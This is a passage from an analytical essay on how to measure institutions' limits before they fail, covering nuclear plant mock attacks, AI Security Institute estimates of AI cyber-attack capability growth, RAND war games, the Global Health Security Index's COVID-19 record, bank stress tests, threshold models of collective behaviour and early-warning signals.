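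The NRC tests the plants with mock attacks, which it describes in its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Inspectors study earlier reports and security plans, run exercises on paper, and then design commando-style raids aimed at possible weaknesses. The attackers try to reach and destroy key equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. Military advisers from US Special Operations Command help judge both sides.

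Before 2001, the NRC tested each nuclear plant with a mock attack about once every eight years, and the attackers often included security officers from the plant itself. The NRC now tests each plant every three years with a specially trained force that must be independent of the guards. Plants run their own exercises in the years between.

Mock attacks on nuclear plants deal with two of the weaknesses in the UK banking rules. A bank chooses its own "severe but plausible" scenarios, whereas the regulator describes the attacker a nuclear plant has to face. The mock attackers also look for the weak point themselves, so the result depends less on whether the plant's managers knew where it was.

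The worst moment is harder to test. The NRC tells plants about an inspection in advance, partly because a second set of guards has to protect the real plant during the exercise. Advance notice is sensible when people are carrying simulated weapons around a reactor site, but it means the exercise can't test how tired guards would respond to a surprise attack on a holiday weekend. Passing also shows only that a plant can defeat the attackers in the description, much as the bank's test showed only that it could meet its four-hour target. Outsiders can't check whether the description is strict enough, because its details are secret.

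Nuclear plants are also easier to defend in this way than most institutions. Unlike a hospital, which has to let in anyone who is ill, a plant can keep strangers out. There are few enough plants for a regulator to stage a raid on each one. The nuclear regulator could take years over its revisions because the size of armed gangs and the weapons they carry don't usually change much from year to year.

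### How fast AI is changing the attacker

Attackers who use AI are changing much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's kind of measurement to cybersecurity, estimating the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

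The NRC took 19 months to make its first revision after 2001. In that time, the tasks would become about five times as long if their length doubled every eight months, and more than 16 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. A written description of an AI-assisted attacker could therefore be badly out of date by the time a regulator approved it.

These figures measure skill at test problems, not damage. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It also limited how much text the models could process, which made them look weaker than they are. The trend doesn't depend on any one model from before Mythos Preview, since leaving one out changes the estimate of 4.7 months to between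 4.1 and 5.0.

AISI also tests models on long, multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. An earlier version had done less well, so an attacker's abilities can improve without a company announcing anything new. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's comment that two years earlier the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

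But the simulated networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with access to them. A real hospital may have staff who notice an intruder, though a small hospital may have few of them working overnight. AISI says its results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems, and it plans to add active defences to future tests.

Defenders can use the same models, as Mozilla did when it fixed 423 flaws in a month. AISI reports that other defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on how to do it. Larger projects take longer. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

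Whether this helps defenders more than attackers depends on who goes first and on which flaws the models miss. Staged release gives developers a chance to go first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its developers use a model to find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker's model misses the same flaws, it will find none of the remaining ten. If it is just as good but finds flaws independently, it will find about nine of them, and one may be enough for an attack.

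A regulator could deal with some of this by requiring a hospital's systems to withstand a week of attacks by a test team, instead of listing the skills an attacker might have. The team would use the best model then available to the public, with a fixed computing budget, so the requirement would become stricter as better models were released, without anyone having to rewrite it. Most hospitals would probably fail at first, so the regulator would also need to give them money and time to make repairs.

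### Attacks on public trust

An attacker may not need to break into anything if enough people already distrust an institution. *Infinite Potential* (2026) summarises seven games about this kind of attack that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The participants played senior US national security officials. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their fears about AI's safety, and later physically attacks AI infrastructure.

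The players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They thought that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough, and that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication from federal agencies. They also thought the foreign messages worked, despite not being especially convincing, because people were already inclined to distrust the government and AI companies. The damage a rumour does in a bank run similarly depends on what people already expect.

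Games like these are good at exposing gaps in a plan before an attack happens. If seven groups of players all need to know who can order a state's police to protect a data centre, and none can find out, the government knows it has a gap to fix. RAND recommends preparing structured playbooks, clarifying who has authority over such campaigns, and improving coordination between federal and state officials. It also recommends that the government treat public trust as a matter of national security, for example by helping displaced workers retrain.

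But the games can't show how likely such a campaign is or how much distrust a country can bear. RAND's scenario assumed that the campaign would exploit existing grievances, so it isn't surprising that players found trust important. The players included former federal officials, but also law students, academics and RAND's own researchers, and each game lasted only two hours. Nobody tested the messages on the public, so the players' belief that people would respond to them is an informed guess. All seven games used the same scenario, so a recurring problem may have come from the scenario rather than from how the US government works.

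RAND could improve its exercise by adding an opposing team whose job is to win, as the NRC does in nuclear inspections. RAND's players all acted for the US government. A second team playing the foreign government could look for the agency that responds slowest or the week when officials are busiest with something else. RAND could then compare how different defences held up against an opponent who adapted to them. The players would still have to guess how millions of people would react, and a survey taken in a calm month might not help them much with that guess.

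## Whether a limit can be measured before it is crossed

How much distrust a country can bear is hard to guess, partly because distrust has no unit. An engineer can describe the load in almost any car crash by the change in the car's velocity, then look up the risk on an injury curve. A court under strain might have more filings, longer hearings, tired judges and a public that no longer believes its verdicts, and nobody knows how to combine these into a single load. People have tried several ways around this problem to find an institution's limit in advance, and real disasters have since tested some of these methods.

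### Indicators in place of a unit

One way is to use indicators, things that researchers can measure in place of something they can't. Gandhi and colleagues have no direct measure of a country's ability to cope with cyberattacks, so they suggest looking at how quickly organisations install security updates, or how many people in the country use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For biological attacks, one indicator is the number of hospital beds.

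Some of the indicators in the Australian trial conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world for healthcare capacity on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' preparedness for epidemics. But it had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A United Nations agency put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in 2024, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the cybersecurity standards that applied to them that year.

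Someone could use these figures to argue that Australia is well or badly prepared. Settling the question would require knowing how much each indicator matters, and Gandhi and colleagues sensibly didn't attempt an overall score. Without a baseline, they also couldn't judge whether 2.5 beds is enough. Their firmest results are suggestions for improvement, such as larger medical stockpiles and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A minister could use that list to decide what to fund but still wouldn't know how large an attack the country could withstand.

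Indicators can also miss an important weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and media at a cost of more than A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues mention the outage, but none of the indicators in their prototype counts how many organisations depend on the same supplier.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* applies the framework to companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. It uses 16 indicators, such as whether someone can halt an agent quickly and whether the company reports incidents publicly. The researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator. Passages were most common in areas where Microsoft can also sell safety, such as security products, and less common on repairing harm to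 people or disclosing incidents.

A company's documents are evidence of what it chooses to publish, and it could write an excellent policy on emergency shutdowns without ever testing a shutdown. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that later researchers check whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. Nobody has done that for AI companies yet, but researchers have done something similar for the Global Health Security Index.

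### A preparedness index meets a pandemic

The index first came out in October 2019, about two months before doctors identified COVID-19. It covered 195 countries and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both later had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries.

Researchers soon checked whether the index had predicted how countries fared in the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* tested the hypothesis that countries with higher scores would have fewer deaths. Using deaths up to July 2020, it instead found a weak correlation between higher scores and more deaths (r = 0.31). Another early paper, on OECD countries, states its conclusion in its title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*. A later paper, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed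 countries fared worse*, reports that most published assessments found the index had failed its first real test.

The failure was partly due to how deaths were counted. Countries with good laboratories identify more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that countries with weak testing commonly identified only one in 50 or 100. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and the disease mostly killed old people. A well-prepared country could therefore appear to have done badly because it counted deaths more fully and had more old people.

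To correct for this, Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would have been normal for the period. For each of 183 countries they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at US rates for each age group

Suppose two countries each had 20,000 excess deaths. At American rates, the older country would be expected to have 40,000 and the younger one 10,000. Dividing actual by expected excess deaths gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, so the younger country did four times as badly for its age structure. Before this adjustment, the index had almost no correlation with excess deaths (r = 0.11). Afterwards, countries with higher scores tended to have lower ratios (r = −0.39). Among countries with similar incomes, five extra points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, a noticeable difference given the world average of 1.79.

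This is the best result the index has had, but it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Many countries don't register every death, so modellers have to estimate the rest. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. They point out that those two models rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which is a reason to trust them less but doesn't prove that IHME is right. Two of the paper's authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the index, and to their credit they published this check even though it weakens their case.

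An earlier analysis, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), used IHME's estimates and found no meaningful association between the index or its components and either how many people caught the disease or how many of those infected died. It adjusted for more factors than Ledesma's team did, including altitude, body weight and smoking. Places where people trusted one another and their government did have fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if trust was the cause, there might have been 40% fewer infections had people everywhere trusted one another at least as much as Danes do. About 61% of the variation in infections between countries remained unexplained.

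The correlation between index scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, those with higher scores had more deaths per person early in the pandemic (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (r = −0.55). A briefing from New Zealand's PHCC, a public health research group, reports that the index predicted deaths well except on islands, probably because islands could close their borders.

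If the link is real, it may have little to do with preparing for epidemics. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Both groups are fairly small, so some of the weakening could be due to a lack of data. But Ledesma and colleagues' results also fit the idea that the link has little to do with epidemic preparation. The index's "risk environment" category, which covers things like government effectiveness and inequality, was the most closely linked to fewer deaths. It was also the only category whose link held with all three sets of death estimates.

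So the index may have worked mainly as a measure of whether a country was rich and well governed. It is a poor guide to any one country's limit. The United States still had the top score in 2021, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' analysis had lower ratios. A hospital also could not have used the American score to work out how many patients it could admit before care got worse.

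### What a stress test leaves out

Bank regulators have a better unit in capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or lenders suffer any. In a stress test of capital, regulators imagine a recession, estimate how much the bank would lose, and check how much capital would be left. Testing an impact tolerance instead means estimating how long a service would be down.

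In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published the results of such a test on 90 banks. To pass, a bank had to keep capital worth at least 5% of its assets, weighted by risk. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, passed with 10.4%. That October it needed a rescue. Belgium bought the group's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

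The test had measured whether losses would use up Dexia's capital, but Dexia ran short of cash. It had bought long-term bonds with short-term loans, which it had to keep renewing. Many lenders stopped renewing them in the summer of 2011, as they grew more worried about the debts of Greece and other European governments. The regulators' scenario included higher borrowing costs, but it didn't include lenders refusing to lend or a European government defaulting.

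Testing a bank against one danger at a time can mislead. Suppose a simplified bank has €5 billion in cash and €95 billion in bonds. It has €10 billion of capital, and it has borrowed €40 billion overnight and the rest for longer. In a test that simulates a recession, it loses €4 billion and passes with €6 billion of capital left. In a separate test, all the overnight lenders leave. The bank pays out its cash and raises the other €35 billion by selling bonds at 80% of their value, which costs it €8.75 billion. It passes again, with €1.25 billion of capital left. If both happen together, it loses €12.75 billion and fails. They often happen together, because lenders leave when they hear about losses.

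American regulators had more success in 2009, when they tested the 19 largest US banks during a financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years if the recession got worse, and regulators told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised what they needed without more government money, none of the 19 failed afterwards, and the panic eased. The scenario was about right, with unemployment averaging 9.3% in 2009 and 9.6% in 2010, compared with the 8.9% and 10.3% that regulators had assumed.

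The regulators also published each bank's results, so investors could see which banks were weak and by how much. But the US Treasury had already promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise it. Like a deposit guarantee, this promise gave people less reason to run, and it probably raised the banks' limits while the regulators were measuring them. Nobody can separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the promise. For a hospital or a court, it is probably better to set aside money for repairs before running the test, since publishing a weakness that nobody can afford to fix may only frighten people.

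### Limits that people hide

Dexia's lenders were partly watching one another, which makes a limit much harder to measure. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

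If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after the first person broke a window, because nobody else would join a single rioter. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for a survey to detect. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would probably attribute the full riot to a crowd of radicals and the broken window to a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

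The quiet crowd is also only one person away from a riot, though an observer who saw 99 people standing still would have no way of knowing this. If anyone else throws a bottle, even by mistake, two people are rioting. Both people with a threshold of 2 then join, followed by everyone else.

Granovetter found the same jump in a less artificial case, where thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 instead of forming an unbroken chain. If their standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 12.2, about six of the 100 people riot, but at 12.3 nearly everybody does. In a large city, a pollster would need about 30,000 honest answers to estimate the standard deviation to within about 0.05. The difference between 12.2 and 12.3 matters less if people can see and respond to only their friends, since a riot may then stop in one neighbourhood. Depositors who share their worries online are closer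 to Granovetter's original model, in which everyone responds to the whole crowd.

People may not answer honestly either. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran uses this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, because opposing them was dangerous while few others did. As the crowds grew, it became safer to stop pretending. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans from early 1990 in which only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise, though many of them had presumably helped to bring it about.

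Kuran's theory is hard to test because anyone can explain a surprise afterwards by saying that people had hidden their views. He recognises that memories are unreliable too, because former supporters of a fallen government have reason to claim they always opposed it.

Pollsters can get around some of this concealment. They might give 500 people three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with, then give another 500 the same three and a fourth, "I would move my savings if my bank were in trouble." If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, about 30% agree with the fourth statement, though nobody has had to admit it. But with groups of this size the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, and it wouldn't show how many other people would have to move their savings before these people moved theirs.

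A limit that depends on what people expect of one another is usually easier to change than to measure. For example, a government can guarantee bank deposits without knowing how close depositors are to a run.

### Slower recovery as a warning

Courts and hospitals give more away in ordinary use, because small surges take longer to clear as the margin shrinks. Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a month, and 300 extra cases arrive at once. The time it needs to clear them is

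months = extra cases / (1,000 − monthly filings)

| Monthly filings | Margin | Time to clear 300 extra cases |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 1.5 months |
| 900 | 100 | 3 months |
| 950 | 50 | 6 months |
| 980 | 20 | 15 months |

A planner can use this in reverse to estimate the court's spare capacity from the time it took to clear a backlog. If the court took six months to clear 300 extra cases, it had room for about 50 more a month. The planner can learn this without overloading the court for long or knowing in advance that its limit was 1,000. The estimate could be too high, though, if clerks worked overtime that they can't keep up, or if judges rushed and made worse judgments.

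Scheffer and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe a similar effect in lakes, the climate and other systems that can tip suddenly from one state to another. As a system gets close to a tipping point, it often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the simplest model,

x(next day) = αx(today) + chance variation

where x is the distance from normal and α is the share of it left a day later. If a hospital has ten more patients than usual and α is 0.5, it has fewer than one extra after four days. If α is 0.9, that takes about 22 days. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so they pile up. The variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − α²), which means that typical swings in patient numbers are twice as large when α is 0.9 as when it is 0.5, even if the daily disturbances are no bigger. Someone could look for both changes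 in a hospital's ordinary records.

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested warning signals on a whole lake. They gradually added largemouth bass until the bass dominated the food web, and compared the lake with a similar one nearby that they left alone. The signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. This is strong evidence that the signals can work, although the researchers knew which lake to watch and what change to expect.

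The method misses some collapses because, as Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge, a large, sudden shock can push a system past its limit without its recovery slowing first. Some collapses may also have a different mechanism. In *Lack of critical slowing down suggests that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions*, Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that prices became more variable before stock market crashes but didn't recover more slowly.

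It also raises false alarms. In a bad flu season, patient numbers swing more widely because the disturbances are bigger, even if the hospital is as resilient as ever. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hospitals are going to collapse this year, and a test detects eight of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the others. Of its 107 alarms, 99 will be false. That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it closes a ward. Studying only past collapses can make the signals look more reliable than this. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) showed that simulated systems that collapse purely by chance often display the signals too, so a signal found before a past collapse may have been meaningless.

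Measuring the signals also requires a long record. With a month of daily figures, an estimate of α near 0.8 has a typical error of about 0.11, too large to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9. A year of figures reduces the error to 0.03, but a load that doubled every four months would be eight times as large by the end of that year. Timing how long it takes to clear a known surge is cruder, but a court could do it several times a year.

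### Rehearsing the failure

Exercises can reveal a weakness that an index misses. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world in 2019. Three years earlier, in October 2016, British officials had rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The official report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". For example, the officials doubted whether social care could look after the patients hospitals would need to discharge.

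Participants in the exercise found part of the limit without anyone dying. But the government had not completed all of the report's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived, and it didn't publish the report until October 2020. The participants were also rehearsing for flu, so they didn't practise the mass testing or the closure of most of the economy that came with COVID-19.

RAND has used games to explore a strain that no country has yet experienced. Between April 2025 and May 2026, it ran 26 games about the economic and social effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of the work people do. The games usually had 10 to 16 players, including former officials, business leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work faster than retraining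 schemes and unemployment systems could respond.

The players also noticed that job losses would both raise the load on the government and lower its limit. If a worker who paid $10,000 a year in income tax starts to receive $20,000 in benefits, the budget is $30,000 worse off. A government that planned only for the benefits would underestimate the strain by a third. Higher taxes on AI companies' profits might fill the gap, but the players worried that a few of these companies could become powerful enough to resist the taxes.

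As in the games about public trust, the players could only guess how much strain a country can bear. RAND's main recommendation is still useful. Governments would monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency fiscal tools in advance, to take effect when worker displacement crosses set thresholds. Legislators would then debate who gets how much before the crisis, just as the court arranged money for extra clerks before it needed them.

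The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a similar trigger for payments in recessions in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019). The government would automatically send people money once the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule fits past US recessions well, but unemployment reached that threshold in the summer of 2024 and no recession followed that year. Part of the rise came from more people looking for work, and there was no wave of layoffs.

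A trigger for payments based on job losses from AI would have the same difficulty, since unemployment can rise for many reasons and a worker may not know whether she lost her job because of AI. It might be better to base the payments on how many people are losing work and not finding new jobs, whatever the cause. The threshold could be fairly low if the first payments were small and easy to stop, because a false alarm would cost little.

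The government would also have to be able to make the payments, and it can measure this limit directly, in claims per day. A state could send simulated claims through a copy of its unemployment system, adding more each day until the system slowed down. Its staff could also practise handling the cases that need a human decision.
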